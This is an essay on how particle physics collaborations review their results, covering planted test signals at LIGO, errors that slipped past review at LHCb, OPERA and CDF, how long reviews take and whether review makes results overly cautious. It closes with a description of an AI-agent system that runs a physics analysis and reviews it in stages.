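Earlier planted signals had less clear outcomes. One, which *Gravitational-Wave Detection using Multivariate Analysis* (2013) dates to 22 September 2007, imitated a short burst of waves. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), only one of the search programs detected it. Noise would produce a similar event about once in 43 years, and the searches together covered the equivalent of 5.1 years, so the probability of a chance event was around 10%. The analysts neither confirmed the burst nor ruled it out. That seems right given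 their evidence, but the test still counts as a planted signal they didn't confirm.

Another fake signal from the same period imitated a merger. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that the search found it, but a data-quality rule excluded it because earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the detector in Louisiana at the time. The analysts studied it anyway, concluded that the shaking did not explain it, and thought they would probably have pursued it if it had been real.

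LIGO lost track of a fourth signal altogether. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026, *GW070605*) were testing a modern search program on old data when they found what looked like a June 2007 signal from two merging neutron stars. It turned out to be an injection that was missing from LIGO's lists. Only one detector was running at the time and the searches of that era needed two, so the original analysts could not have seen it, and it went unreported for 18 years.

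LIGO and Virgo firmly confirmed one of these four signals at the time. Four signals are too few to give a rate, and the reasons they did not firmly confirm the other three differ so much that an average would mean little. Different methods also gave different answers for the same signal. Hayama (2011), in *Blind Injection Studies in LVC*, notes that one analysis missed even Big Dog because a burst of noise nine seconds earlier had spoiled its estimate of the background.

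People who know that fakes are possible may behave differently, too. In a talk, LIGO (2017) jokes about a tired scientist who decides that an event is probably fake and goes to bed, but also argues that the possibility of a fake was useful because it gave everyone a reason to doubt what they already believed.

A particle physics collaboration could adapt the idea by taking a finished analysis, removing a calibration factor or a source of background, and asking an ARC to review the altered copy. No collaboration appears to have tried this. The test would take months of skilled people's time, and the collaboration would need to keep better records than LIGO did in 2007 to ensure that the altered version never reached a conference. The test would also cover only the kinds of error its designers could think of.

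### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Medical journals have tested whether their referees catch errors planted in papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the British Medical Journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who replied found an average of two. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent reviewers for the same journal three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors. Some of them then received training, which made little difference. The averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

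A single referee therefore caught between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. If three such people reviewed a paper independently, each with a 29% chance of catching any given error, the probability that at least one of them would catch it is

$$1-(1-0.29)^3 \approx 0.64$$

and they would still miss more than a third. The true figure would probably be worse, because all three would tend to find the same easy errors.

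An ARC should do better than the medical referees did. Its members have months instead of hours, know the detector, and can demand another plot when an answer doesn't satisfy them. But the referees had an advantage, because every planted error was visible in the manuscript. A bug like the one at CDF may leave no trace in the analysis note, so even a reviewer who reads every page carefully could have no chance of catching it.

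## Which errors got past internal review, and why?

Bugs of this kind have been published. When the LHC restarted at a higher energy in 2015, LHCb measured how often the collisions produced particles containing a charm quark. Its physicists had results within weeks of the first data, presented them at a conference that year, and later published them in a journal. Part of the result was wrong, and so were several other LHCb measurements from 2015. Vladimir Gligorov, one of the charm analysts, failed to find the common cause in time. His thesis, *Conceptualization, implementation, and commissioning of real-time analysis in the High Level Trigger*, devotes a chapter to what happened.

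### Code that did not match the analysis note

No detector records every decay, so analysts divide the number they count by the efficiency, the fraction of decays that the detector and the selection keep. If they count 1,000 decays at an efficiency of 50%, there were 2,000, but if they wrongly believe the efficiency is 40%, they report 2,500.

The LHCb team made this sort of mistake with the D⁰, a neutral charm meson. Some D⁰ mesons are produced when a heavier particle decays into a D⁰ and a slow pion. To save computing time and storage, the team simulated only these D⁰ mesons, and assumed that the pion would not affect the efficiency. But the code also required the pion to pass through the detector, so it counted a D⁰ as lost whenever the pion missed the detector, even if the detector would have recorded the D⁰. This made the efficiency too low and therefore the production rate too high,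 especially near the edge of the detector's coverage.

Somebody had also overwritten correct code with an older, incorrect version while merging two branches of the software. This error had a much smaller effect, and the team noticed it only while preparing the erratum for the pion bug.

Gligorov argues that reviewers could not reasonably have found either bug, because LHCb reviews the analysis note. The note described the method the analysts intended, which was correct, but the code did something else. The analysts found the pion bug when they reused the program to measure charm production at a lower collision energy. Gligorov thinks it highly likely that nobody would have found it without that second measurement.

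Rerunning the code, as LIGO's reviewers must, would have given the same wrong number. Freezing the code before unblinding would only have preserved the wrong version. Reading it line by line might have worked, but Gligorov doubts that an outsider would have been more likely than the team to spot the mistakes. A separate team writing its own program would have had a better chance, but physicists rarely duplicate an analysis. Younger physicists in particular want to share more code, and Gligorov considers it an open question whether sharing will reduce errors overall.

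### A correction that everybody trusted

The errors in the other 2015 measurements came from the simulation of LHCb's vertex detector, which surrounds the point where the protons collide. Radiation gradually damages this detector, and the simulation includes a model of the damage. During the shutdown before 2015, LHCb added a term with the wrong mathematical form to this model. As a result, the simulated detector missed too many particle tracks, particularly those at large angles to the beam.

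Physicists noticed the discrepancy very early in 2015, and the detector experts soon understood the cause. LHCb had a standard remedy, so it did not regenerate the affected simulations. Analysts sort tracks into bins by direction and momentum, and a table gives a correction factor for each bin, which is the ratio of the real efficiency to the simulated one. People throughout the collaboration assumed that the tables were meant for this situation.

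LHCb measures the correction factors with muons from the decay of the J/ψ, a well-understood particle. One factor per bin is good enough if the true correction hardly varies within the bin, or if the muons are spread across the bin in the same way as the tracks in the analysis. In early 2015, neither condition held. The bins were also wide because there were few muons.

An invented bin shows how much this can matter. Let the true factor be 1.2 in one half of the bin and 1.0 in the other, with a quarter of the muons but three quarters of the charm tracks in the half that needs 1.2. The table then gives 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.05, when the right factor for the charm tracks is 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 1.15. The team was measuring a decay of the D⁰ into two particles, and each track needs its own factor, so the final rate would be too high by

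$$\left(\frac{1.15}{1.05}\right)^2 \approx 1.20$$

or about 20%. The charm measurement also suffered in another way. The automatic system that chose which events to keep had counted hits in the vertex detector, so the faulty simulation gave the wrong efficiency for that step too, with an even larger effect.

The team had planned to measure the same D⁰ rate using a decay into four particles, which might have exposed the problem. In the invented bin, four tracks would make the rate about 44% too high instead of 20%, so the two measurements would disagree. The analysts dropped the check because they were short of time and because the four-particle sample was smaller and less pure. Gligorov adds that they were too confident that they knew what they were doing.

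In this case, the analysts had already skipped one of their own checks because of the hurry. Junk and Lyons may still be right that a collaboration can push a high-profile result through review quickly without compromising the review, if enough people work on it. Reviewers who asked about the tracking would presumably have learned that the team had used the standard table, which would have sounded like a good answer.

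An erratum to the charm paper appeared in 2017, about two years after the conference. LHCb has since reconsidered how it reviews analyses that correct for differences between simulation and data. Gligorov thinks the collaboration could have avoided at least one erratum, and possibly several, by regenerating the simulations, even if this had delayed other work. But it would then probably not have learned that its tables work only for small differences.

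### Hadrons that looked like electrons

A more famous LHCb error concerned a possible discovery. In the Standard Model, electrons and muons behave alike apart from their masses. LHCb tested this by measuring how often a B⁺ meson decays into a kaon and two muons, compared with a kaon and two electrons. The ratio, called $R_K$, should be 1 to within about 1%. LHCb reported its result in March 2021, and CERN Courier covered it in *New data strengthens RK flavour anomaly* (2021). The full paper, *Test of lepton universality in beauty-quark decays* (2021), gave a value of 0.846 with an uncertainty of about 0.04. This was 3.1 sigma below the prediction, and if later measurements had confirmed it, physicists would have needed a new force or particle to explain it.

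The analysts had been careful. They settled the method and finished the cross-checks before they looked at the value of $R_K$. Their main difficulty was that electrons radiate energy as they cross the detector, which makes them harder to measure than muons. They therefore compared each rare decay with a much more common one, in which the B⁺ produces a kaon and a J/ψ and the J/ψ turns into the same pair of particles:

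$$R_K=\frac{N(K\mu\mu)}{N(KJ/\psi,\ J/\psi\to\mu\mu)}\bigg/\frac{N(Kee)}{N(KJ/\psi,\ J/\psi\to ee)}$$

Here $N$ is a number of decays after correction for efficiency. If the analysts overestimate the efficiency for electrons, they do so by nearly the same factor in both electron samples, so the mistake cancels.

LHCb checked its measurement of $R_K$ in several ways. The J/ψ is known to decay equally often into electrons and muons, so that ratio should be 1, and LHCb measured 0.981 ± 0.020. When the collaboration replaced the rare decay with one involving a heavier relative of the J/ψ, the full double ratio was 0.997 ± 0.011. $R_K$ was also consistent across years, magnet settings and ways of selecting events. The paper passed LHCb's internal review and then peer review at *Nature Physics*.

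These tests showed that LHCb could measure real electrons well, but the sample also contained some pions and kaons misidentified as electrons. They inflated the electron count and lowered the ratio, while the muon sample had no comparable problem. An electron count about 12% too high would lower the ratio from 0.949, the value LHCb later published, to 0.846.

The J/ψ tests could hardly have revealed this error, because decays through the J/ψ are orders of magnitude more common than the rare ones. Enough misidentified decays to badly distort the rare sample would have had little effect on the J/ψ sample. The 2021 team had considered decays in which the detector misidentifies two particles at once, and had judged that its selection reduced them to a negligible level.

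In December 2022, LHCb published a new analysis of the same data, *Measurement of lepton universality parameters in B+→K+ℓ+ℓ− and B0→K∗0ℓ+ℓ− decays* (2022). $R_K$ was now 0.949, about one sigma from the prediction. The team calculated that its stricter requirements for identifying electrons should raise the ratio by 0.064, and that accounting for the remaining particles misidentified as electrons should raise it by another 0.038. The total, 0.102, is almost exactly the difference between the two published values. Choosing somewhat different events from the same data would typically move the ratio by only 0.033. The error was more than eight times the systematic uncertainty of 0.012 that LHCb had quoted in 2021, which was meant to cover mistakes of every kind.

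To estimate how many particles had been misidentified as electrons, the new team reversed the electron requirements and collected a sample rich in such particles. It then weighted each event by the probability that such a particle would pass the normal selection (Langenbruch, 2023, *b→sℓℓ and Lepton Universality at LHCb*). This method gives the total without a list of every decay that contributes to it. In 2021, the analysts had instead considered particular decays and dismissed them, which works only if they think of every decay that matters and judge each one correctly.

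The team also left particles misidentified as electrons out of its calculation and made the electron requirements steadily stricter. The ratio changed at first, then levelled off at a value consistent with the main result. This test needs no new data, and a reviewer could have asked for it in 2021.

LHCb's own members found the error, 21 months after the collaboration announced its 2021 result. According to EPFL's *Lepton universality restored*, Renato Quagliani led the work, with physicists from institutes in France, Germany, Britain, China and Switzerland. The Jerusalem Post reported that the work had taken five years, so it must have been under way at the time of the announcement. How much the new team suspected by then isn't public. LHCb's spokesperson, Chris Parkes, told CERN Courier's *LHCb brings leptons into line* (2022) that the earlier analysis had underestimated the background.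 In Scientific American's *Hint of Crack in Standard Model Vanishes in LHC Data*, the theorist Gino Isidori praised the collaboration for being "honest" about its earlier problems but regretted that finding them had taken so long.

Blinding may have made this error easier to miss. An analyst who had seen a ratio of 0.85 early on would probably have looked for the reason, and might have found the misidentified particles. But looking for errors only when a result seems odd is the bias that blinding is meant to prevent. The case is a better argument for rechecking the background estimate after unblinding, and publishing both numbers as STAR's rule requires, than for giving up blinding.

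### OPERA's early neutrinos

OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos that CERN had sent through 730 kilometres of rock. In September 2011 the collaboration announced that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds, making it a six-sigma result. The collaboration presented the result as a puzzle it could not solve and asked other physicists to examine it.

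The result had survived unusually thorough checks. The analysts had worked blind, using out-of-date timing corrections until they settled their method. They then spent months looking for a mistake, and specialists from Swiss and German measurement institutes checked the timing link between the two laboratories. Some members still doubted the result and declined to sign the paper. In the autumn, CERN sent much shorter pulses so that OPERA could time individual neutrinos without a complicated statistical fit. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. This ruled out a fault in the fit, but the new measurement relied on the same clock.

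The problem was a poorly connected fibre-optic cable that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver to OPERA's main clock. Because too little light got through, the electronics took longer to register each pulse, and the clock ran about 73 nanoseconds late, which made neutrinos that arrived on time seem early. The clock also had a slightly inaccurate oscillator, which shifted the result by about 15 nanoseconds in the other direction. Together, the two faults explained nearly all of the effect.

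OPERA's members found the cable fault while rechecking the timing system that winter, and disclosed it in February 2012, five months after the announcement. They confirmed the explanation with cosmic-ray muons that had passed through both OPERA and LVD, a neighbouring detector with a separate clock. The two detectors' times had disagreed from 2008 until the team repaired the connection in December 2011, so the fault predated all the neutrino data in the analysis. In March 2012 ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, reported from its own measurement that the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light, within its uncertainty.

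The OPERA members who declined to sign the paper were right to doubt the result, but they had not traced the error to the cable. Such general doubt can lead a collaboration to word its paper cautiously, as OPERA did, but it doesn't help anyone locate the error.

### CDF's extra pairs of jets

In April 2011, CDF reported an unexpected bump in collisions that produced a W boson and two jets. The two jets often had a combined mass about 155 times the proton's, as if they came from an unknown particle. The significance was 3.2 sigma, and it rose to 4.1 sigma about a month later with more data.

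A significance that grows like this looks encouraging. But the number of excess events rises in proportion to the data, while the random scatter rises only with the square root, and this is equally true if the excess comes from a fault. CDF had increased its data from 4.3 to 7.3 of the units that physicists use for such samples, so an excess with any constant cause should have grown to

$$3.2\times\sqrt{\frac{7.3}{4.3}}\approx 4.2$$

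which is close to what CDF saw. The growth was evidence against a fluctuation, but it couldn't distinguish a new particle from a mistake.

In June 2011, DØ, the other large experiment at the same collider, looked for the bump and did not find it. CDF's physicists took much longer to explain it. Their final paper on the subject, published in 2014, used the full data set and reported no significant excess. They had learned that jets from quarks and jets from gluons (the particles that hold quarks together) needed different energy corrections in the simulation, and they had improved their estimate of a background in which a jet is mistaken for an electron. Like LHCb's tables, the jet energy correction was a standard tool, and a reviewer of one analysis would normally have had no reason to question it.

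### Telling errors from bad luck

Review cannot prevent statistical fluctuations, which probably explain the hints of a heavy particle that ATLAS and CMS saw in 2015. A collaboration that carried out 1,000 independent searches without mistakes should still expect one or two excesses of at least three sigma, because each search has a 0.135% chance of producing one by fluctuation alone.

Physicists can usually tell a fluctuation from an error by changing the data or the method, but not both. A fluctuation tends to fade when they collect new data and keep the method, while an error persists. If they instead reanalyse the same data with a new method, an error may disappear, but most of a fluctuation should remain. By both tests, LHCb's electron result was mainly an error. It became more conspicuous as new data were added between 2014 and 2021, then vanished when a team analysed the same collisions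 differently.

The cause of a wrong result isn't always clear. Several experiments wrongly reported a five-quark particle, the Θ⁺. Junk and Lyons list poor background estimates, selections that analysts chose without blinding, and unlucky fluctuations among the possible causes. Any of these could have made a small excess look like a discovery, and years later it may be impossible to say how much each contributed.

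### Why another layer may not help

After a failure like OPERA's, whether another round of review would help depends on why the existing rounds missed the error.

Imagine three layers of review that each catch 60% of errors, independently of one another. Each layer misses 40% of what reaches it, so the fraction that gets through all three is

$$0.4\times0.4\times0.4=0.064$$

or 6.4%. Now imagine that a quarter of all errors are invisible to every layer, as the loose cable was to anyone reading an analysis note. Each layer still catches 60% of the total, but all of its catches must come from the visible 75%, so it finds 0.60 / 0.75 = 80% of those and misses 20%. The fraction that gets through is

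$$0.25+0.75\times0.2^3=0.256$$

or 25.6%, four times as many. The same sums for other numbers of layers give the following results.

| Layers | Errors missed if layers are independent | Errors missed if a quarter are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 25.1% |

If review layers miss errors independently, a fourth layer removes more than half of the errors left by the first three, but if the layers share blind spots, it removes only about one in fifty. A single layer catches the same share of errors in both cases, so a collaboration could measure how well one committee performs and still not know how much adding another would help.

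A different kind of check would help far more. A fourth layer that caught 60% of the invisible errors and none of the others would cut the missed errors from 25.6% to 0.6% + 0.25 × 40% = 10.6%, even though it would look useless if tested on ordinary mistakes.

The percentages are invented, and real errors don't divide so neatly. The particles misidentified as electrons didn't show up in the J/ψ tests but were easy to see once somebody tightened the selection. LHCb's tracking problem was visible from early 2015, but people missed that the remedy didn't work. An error can therefore go unnoticed only because everybody asks the same questions, and a reviewer who asks a different one may find it without special access.

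The calculation also suggests why the known failures look so alike. After three layers of review, about 98% of the surviving errors in the example are of the invisible kind, though these were only a quarter of the errors made. Published mistakes are therefore a poor guide to what goes wrong in an ordinary analysis. They are also compatible with Junk and Lyons's view that particle physicists publish reliable results "nearly all of the time", since the published record omits errors caught during review, such as missing calibration factors.

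Another measurement usually exposed the errors in these cases, sometimes using existing data. The muons that revealed OPERA's timing fault had been passing through both detectors for years before anyone compared the clocks.

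## What does internal review cost in time and in caution?

Another layer of review takes time even when it finds no errors. It may also make results too cautious, if analysts enlarge their uncertainties to satisfy reviewers. Several physicists have measured how cautious published LHC results are, but there is much less public information about how long internal review takes.

### How long a review lasts

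Neither CMS nor ATLAS appears to have published statistics on how long its reviews take. The evidence comes mostly from single papers, and the starting point for measuring review time differs in each account.

The CMS three-boson paper went through about four months of review. The CDF search for supersymmetric Higgs bosons took about 18 months to go from its first preliminary result in late 2007 to submission in June (apparently 2009), but for at least the first six months the team had no paper to review. According to Conway, the student who had done much of the work was writing a thesis, and Conway started the draft only after June 2008. Conway admits the team could have saved time there.

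Review took the remaining year or so, but little of that was compulsory waiting. CDF required two weeks between the two presentations for re-approval, two weeks for the collaboration to comment on each draft, and 48 hours after the final presentation. With two drafts, these periods total 44 days, and halving the comment periods would have saved only two weeks. For most of the year, people were either working on the paper or had yet to find time for it. Answering the reviewers' questions took weeks of new analysis, and replying to comments could take many more weeks if the authors were busy.

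Meanwhile, CDF had more than tripled its data, but the paper still used only collisions recorded up to mid-2007. In a search limited by random scatter, three times the data would have improved the sensitivity by a factor of about √3, or 1.7. Conway says the case may be an extreme example.

CMS was much faster with its measurement of W boson pair production in collisions from the LHC's current run. MIT's *Fast CMS submission for publication* (2024) reports that the team first showed the result at a conference at the end of March 2024 and had submitted the paper by 7 June, about ten weeks later. Those ten weeks can't be compared directly with the four months for the three-boson paper, because CMS approves a result before anyone shows it at a conference, so much of the review had already happened. MIT calls this one of the really fast cases and says the big LHC collaborations have struggled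 in recent years to publish quickly. The lead analyst had served on a CMS task force on speeding up publication.

Complaints about slow publication date back to at least 2003. *Quaero*, an article from that year about automatically testing theories against collider data, includes an invented timeline "on the quick side of average". Going from idea to publication takes about two years, and the collaboration review finishes in three months, "an unprecedented clip". The timeline is partly a joke, but it suggests that physicists already considered a three-month review fast.

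It is possible to estimate a rough average for CMS from the slides by Olsen and Malgeri. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, the average time in the queue equals the number of items waiting divided by the number that leave each week. In June 2015, CMS had 128 papers under review and was publishing about two and a half a week, which gives

$$\frac{128}{2.5}\approx 51\ \text{weeks}$$

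For the 84 papers that were near or past pre-approval, the same calculation gives about 34 weeks, twice as long as the three-boson review. Either figure could easily be wrong by half, because CMS was still clearing papers from the collider's first run and some of the 128 may never have reached a journal.

### Fast tracks

Conway says that CDF could publish a "hot" result within weeks, though it rarely did. Before the LHC had physics results, Conway expected its experiments to submit a paper on any striking discovery when they announced it, so that a rival could not publish first. Conway expected them to present ordinary results at conferences and publish them later.

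A slow review does less harm to an ordinary result than you would expect from the dates, because other physicists can use the preliminary number while they wait for the paper. For a discovery, the review has to finish before the announcement, so the collaboration is in the greatest hurry over the results where a mistake would be most embarrassing.

Chekanov argues that blinding can also delay an analysis significantly, because physicists spend the time before unblinding on theoretical models, imprecise simulations and systematic uncertainties for data they haven't seen. Looking at the data directly, as Chekanov recommends for simple searches, might well be faster, but Chekanov gives no durations. Checking every odd bump thoroughly would also take time.

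### How to test for caution

Uncertainties that are too large make a result less informative. They weaken the limits a search can set, and they can make a real signal look like an ordinary fluctuation.

One way to detect misstated backgrounds and uncertainties is to collect the p-values from many searches. If there are no new particles and the analysts have stated both correctly, the p-values should be uniformly distributed, with a tenth below 0.1, a fifth below 0.2, and so on. If the uncertainties are too large, the observed counts will be closer to the predictions than expected, and the p-values will bunch in the middle. If the background estimates are too high, there will be too few small p-values.

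Another way is to use the limits from searches that find nothing. The paper on such a search usually includes a plot of the highest production rate that the data allow for a particle of each mass. The plot also shows the limit the analysts expected if there was no signal, with one-sigma and two-sigma bands around it. An excess of events raises the observed limit above the expected one, and a deficit lowers it. The observed limit should fall inside the one-sigma band about 68% of the time and the two-sigma band about 95%.

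If the bands are $k$ times as wide as they should be and the scatter follows a bell curve, then

$$\text{fraction inside the } n\text{-sigma band} = 2\Phi(nk)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of a given point. Bands 50% too wide, for example, would contain 87% and 99.7% of the observed limits.

### Early results from supersymmetry searches

*Evidence for Conservatism in LHC SUSY Searches* (Nachman and Rudelius, 2012) was the first of these studies. Nachman and Rudelius selected 137 signal regions that overlapped as little as possible from 14 papers based on 2011 data, seven each from ATLAS and CMS. Where one region contained another, they subtracted the smaller from the larger to get two separate samples. They also allowed for event counts being whole numbers, which makes the distribution of even correct p-values slightly uneven.

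The p-values did not match the expected distribution, and a mismatch at least that large would occur by chance only 1.8% of the time. Too many p-values were between 0.2 and 0.8, and too few were below 0.3. Nachman and Rudelius thought overestimated uncertainties were the most likely cause, but they were cautious about this explanation because they had looked for it only after seeing the distribution.

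In a follow-up, *Investigating the Quantum Properties of Jets* (Nachman, 2016) examined 2012 data from 449 signal regions in 29 papers. This time, the number of large excesses was about as expected, but there were too few large deficits, by 3.2 sigma. Nachman could not tell which of three explanations was correct. The true uncertainties might not follow the simple curves the study assumed, the predictions might have a bias that the stated uncertainties didn't cover, or new particles might be adding a few events in some regions.

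These two studies are now mainly of historical interest because they cover the LHC's first few years and had to guess the shape of the uncertainties from a single published number.

### What the recent limits show

Açıksöz, Çark and colleagues (2019) used the limits instead in *A Meta-Analysis of LHC Results*. In 56 ATLAS and CMS papers from 2016 to 2018, 69.0% of the ATLAS limits and 74.0% of the CMS limits were inside the one-sigma band, which should contain about 68%. CMS therefore looked slightly too cautious, but they warned that their error estimates were unreliable because they had treated neighbouring points on a plot as independent.

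Sahin and Özcan (2026), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, repeated the study on 55 papers from 2020 to 2025 with nearly 400 plots. Their software read each limit from the lines in the published figure. It used only the masses at which the analysts had calculated a limit and ignored the straight segments drawn between those points. Where they could check these readings against published tables, 1,522 of 1,523 points agreed.

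To estimate the uncertainty, Sahin and Özcan repeatedly drew random sets of papers from their collection, allowing repeats, and recorded how much the answer varied. The resulting one-sigma uncertainties were three to nine times as large as those from the simple method. They also applied the new method to a larger set of papers from the earlier period. In the results below, each group of similar plots counts equally.

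| Papers | CMS, one-sigma band | CMS, two-sigma band | ATLAS, one-sigma band | ATLAS, two-sigma band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the bands are right | 68.3% | 95.4% | 68.3% | 95.4% |
| 2016–2018 | 75.1 ± 3.4% | 96.2 ± 1.6% | 65.4 ± 3.5% | 94.5 ± 1.9% |
| 2020–2025 | 66.1 ± 4.4% | 95.3 ± 1.9% | 73.3 ± 7.6% | 99.2 ± 0.4% |

The recent CMS limits fall inside the bands about as often as they should. The ATLAS figure for the one-sigma band is also compatible with the correct value, but only about one in 125 ATLAS limits was outside the two-sigma band, when about one in 22 should have been. By the formula above, ATLAS bands about a third too wide would explain this. They would also put about 81% of the limits inside the one-sigma band, which is roughly one standard deviation above the measured 73.3%.

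The ATLAS result depends a good deal on which papers are in the sample. Leaving out one of the 28 could raise the one-sigma figure by 7.6 percentage points, though no single paper accounted for the overall pattern. Özcan belongs to ATLAS and co-authored its papers in the study, so it is reassuring that the findings aren't favorable to ATLAS.

### Other reasons for wide bands

Too many limits can fall inside the bands even when physicists haven't exaggerated any uncertainty. This can happen in searches where only a few events are expected, because the observed count can't fall far below the expected one. In simulations of a search with one expected event, Sahin and Özcan found that 92% of the observed limits were inside the one-sigma band and none were below it. With 50 expected events, the figures were close to normal, with 71% inside the one-sigma band and 97% inside the two-sigma band.

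The observed limit is also more likely to fall inside the expected band if analysts fit the background to the observed data before calculating the expected limit, because the band then partly follows the data. They can instead calculate the expected limit from their original prediction, before using the data. Common statistical programs fit first by default, which surprises even experienced users. Sahin and Özcan searched the papers and found none that stated which method it used.

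In Sahin and Özcan's simulations, the fit made a large difference only when the background was uncertain by half or more and was estimated mainly from the signal region. In those cases, up to about 99% of the limits were inside the two-sigma band. When a control region fixed the background, both methods gave the same fractions of limits inside the band. Since most searches use control regions, Sahin and Özcan doubt that the fit explains the whole ATLAS result.

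Small numbers of events don't fully explain it either. They mainly reduce how many limits fall below the bands, but the ATLAS sample had almost no limits above or below the two-sigma band. Sahin and Özcan conclude that the best explanation is a combination of small numbers and bands that are too wide, which could be because uncertainties were estimated cautiously, or partly because of the fit.

### Does review make analysts too cautious?

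Review could easily lead analysts to overstate their uncertainties. Reviewers will question an uncertainty that looks too small, but they have little reason to object to one that looks too large. If a reviewer doubts part of the background estimate, the analysts can spend weeks studying it, as the CDF team did, or they can add another uncertainty instead. A collaboration that pushes its analysts to finish review faster may therefore get more cautious results.

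These additions build up. In the invented search with 24 expected background events, random scatter contributes about √24 = 4.9 events to the uncertainty. Suppose the systematic uncertainty is correctly 3 events, which makes the total 5.7. If the analysts then settle three separate doubts by adding 3 events of uncertainty for each, the total becomes

$$\sqrt{24+3^2+3^2+3^2+3^2}\approx 7.7$$

or about 35% more than it should be. The first addition raises the total by only 13%, so none of the three would seem unreasonable on its own. The limit on the signal would be weaker by roughly a third. More data could not make up for this by reducing random scatter alone, because the four systematic terms by themselves come to 6 events, which is already more than the correct total of 5.7.

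Chekanov describes enlarging an uncertainty after unblinding reveals a surprising result as the "safer" approach, but doesn't say that reviewers ask for it. Analysts may do it unprompted, because a false discovery would embarrass them too.

The CMS results are evidence against a simple link between review and caution. CMS reviews its papers about as heavily as ATLAS does, but its recent bands are about right. In the earlier period, CMS looked too cautious, while ATLAS did not. There is no public sign that the two collaborations changed their review systems in a way that would explain the reversal. However, the test measures only the net effect, so caution in some places at CMS might be cancelling out uncertainties that analysts overlooked in others.

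Unequal scrutiny is another possible cause. Nachman remarks in a footnote that people often "worry less" about deficits than about excesses, and so examine them less closely. An excess might be a discovery, so reviewers want to know whether the background estimate is too low. An estimate that is too high is just as much a mistake, but the deficit it can produce would not be announced as a new particle.

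If closer scrutiny of excesses strongly affected published results, analysts would explain away or shrink many excesses and leave deficits alone, so there would be too few excesses. The 2011 searches partly fit that pattern. In the 2012 searches, however, deficits were missing instead, and the recent ATLAS limits are also scarcest on the side where deficits would put them. Reviewers may well look harder at excesses, but this can't be the main reason for the pattern in the later data.

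Even if review does lead collaborations to state somewhat larger uncertainties, this offers little protection against serious errors. LHCb's error in comparing electrons with muons was more than eight times its stated systematic uncertainty, so making that uncertainty a third larger would hardly have helped.

### How to isolate the effect of review

None of these studies compares reviewed results with unreviewed ones. A collaboration could do this by recording the background estimate and every uncertainty when an analysis enters review, when the analysts unblind it, and when the paper goes to a journal. It could then calculate the expected limits for each version, using the original prediction each time, and count how many observed limits fall inside the bands. If 68% were inside the one-sigma band before review and 75% afterwards, review probably caused the increase.

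The comparison would need fewer papers than the existing studies, because each analysis would serve as its own control. It would also require knowing the reason for each change, since a reviewer who finds a real source of uncertainty makes the uncertainty band wider and more accurate. The collaboration could test for unequal scrutiny by checking whether analysts changed their uncertainties more often after unblinding an excess than after unblinding a deficit of the same size.

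Outsiders can't properly measure how internal review affects caution by comparing conference results with final papers. Much of the review happens before a result reaches a conference, and analysts sometimes give preliminary results deliberately large uncertainties that they expect to reduce later. The comparison could therefore suggest that review makes physicists less cautious, even if the earlier rounds made them more cautious.

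The counting now takes fairly little work. Sahin and Özcan used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to extend and check their code and rerun the analyses, and they remark that a student who did as much would have deserved co-authorship. Persuading a collaboration to keep the earlier versions and let somebody compare them would be harder.

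## What happened when AI agents ran a copy of this review?

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues introduced Just Furnish Context (JFC) in March 2026 in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, which they revised in June. In JFC, AI agents (AI models that plan, run code and act over many steps) carry out a particle physics analysis, and other agents review it in stages copied from the collaborations' own reviews. Keeping every version of an analysis is much easier when software does the work, and JFC logs each stage, including how often the reviewers sent the work back.

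Moreno and colleagues, from MIT and CERN, tried the system on public data from the CMS, ALEPH and DELPHI detectors. The last two were at LEP, an earlier CERN collider that used electrons and positrons. The team presents the results as a demonstration and does not guarantee that the physics is correct. On the project's website, they warn that the analyses had not yet been through peer review or a collaboration's review.

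### From a prompt to an analysis note

A JFC run starts with a written prompt that names the measurement and the location of the data. An "orchestrator" agent splits the work into phases and starts a new agent for each task. These agents have no memory of earlier tasks and receive only the files they need. In the March version, they were all Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Physicists give the agents written guidance in two parts, a methodology and a set of conventions. The methodology lists what the agents must produce in each phase and which reviews the work must pass. The conventions contain guidance on particular techniques, such as which systematic uncertainties are standard for a type of measurement, and physicists update them after each analysis. Within these limits, the agents choose the event selection, the background estimate and the statistical method.

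| Phase | What the agents do | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Study two or three published analyses, plan the method, define what to hide | Four agents |
| Exploration | Take stock of the data, the detector and the theory | The agents check their own work |
| Selection and background | Write the selection, test the background estimate in control and validation regions | One reviewer |
| Expected results | Evaluate each systematic uncertainty, fit simulated data, test injected signals | Four agents |
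| Partial unblinding | Fit 10% of the signal region, draft the analysis note | Four agents, then a person |
| Full unblinding | Fit all the data, compare with the earlier fits | One reviewer and an automatic plot checker |
| Documentation | Write the final analysis note | Five agents |

JFC's reviewers judge the strategy before the agents have written any analysis code, when acting on an objection to the whole approach takes little work. An ARC at CMS begins its review when the analysis is well advanced. But JFC's review is light after full unblinding, when analysts are most tempted to adjust the analysis. At CMS, analysts still face their ARC and collaboration-wide review at that point.

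### Reviewers, arbiter and red flags

Six agents take part in the review in the March version: five reviewers and an arbiter.

The physics reviewer acts as an ARC member. It receives the original prompt and the document under review, but not the methodology, the conventions, the checklists or any earlier comments. Moreno and colleagues withhold these so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. No collaboration described earlier restricts its reviewers' information this strictly, since an ARC member has usually used the collaboration's standard methods for years. Without the earlier comments, however, the physics reviewer can't tell whether the analysts dealt with the previous round's objections.

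The critical reviewer reads the guidance and checks the analysis against it row by row. It also compares the work with published analyses, asks what a competing group's analysis would include that this one lacks, and looks for anything that has got worse since an earlier phase. A constructive reviewer suggests improvements and notes what is good, and a rendering reviewer checks the layout of the final document.

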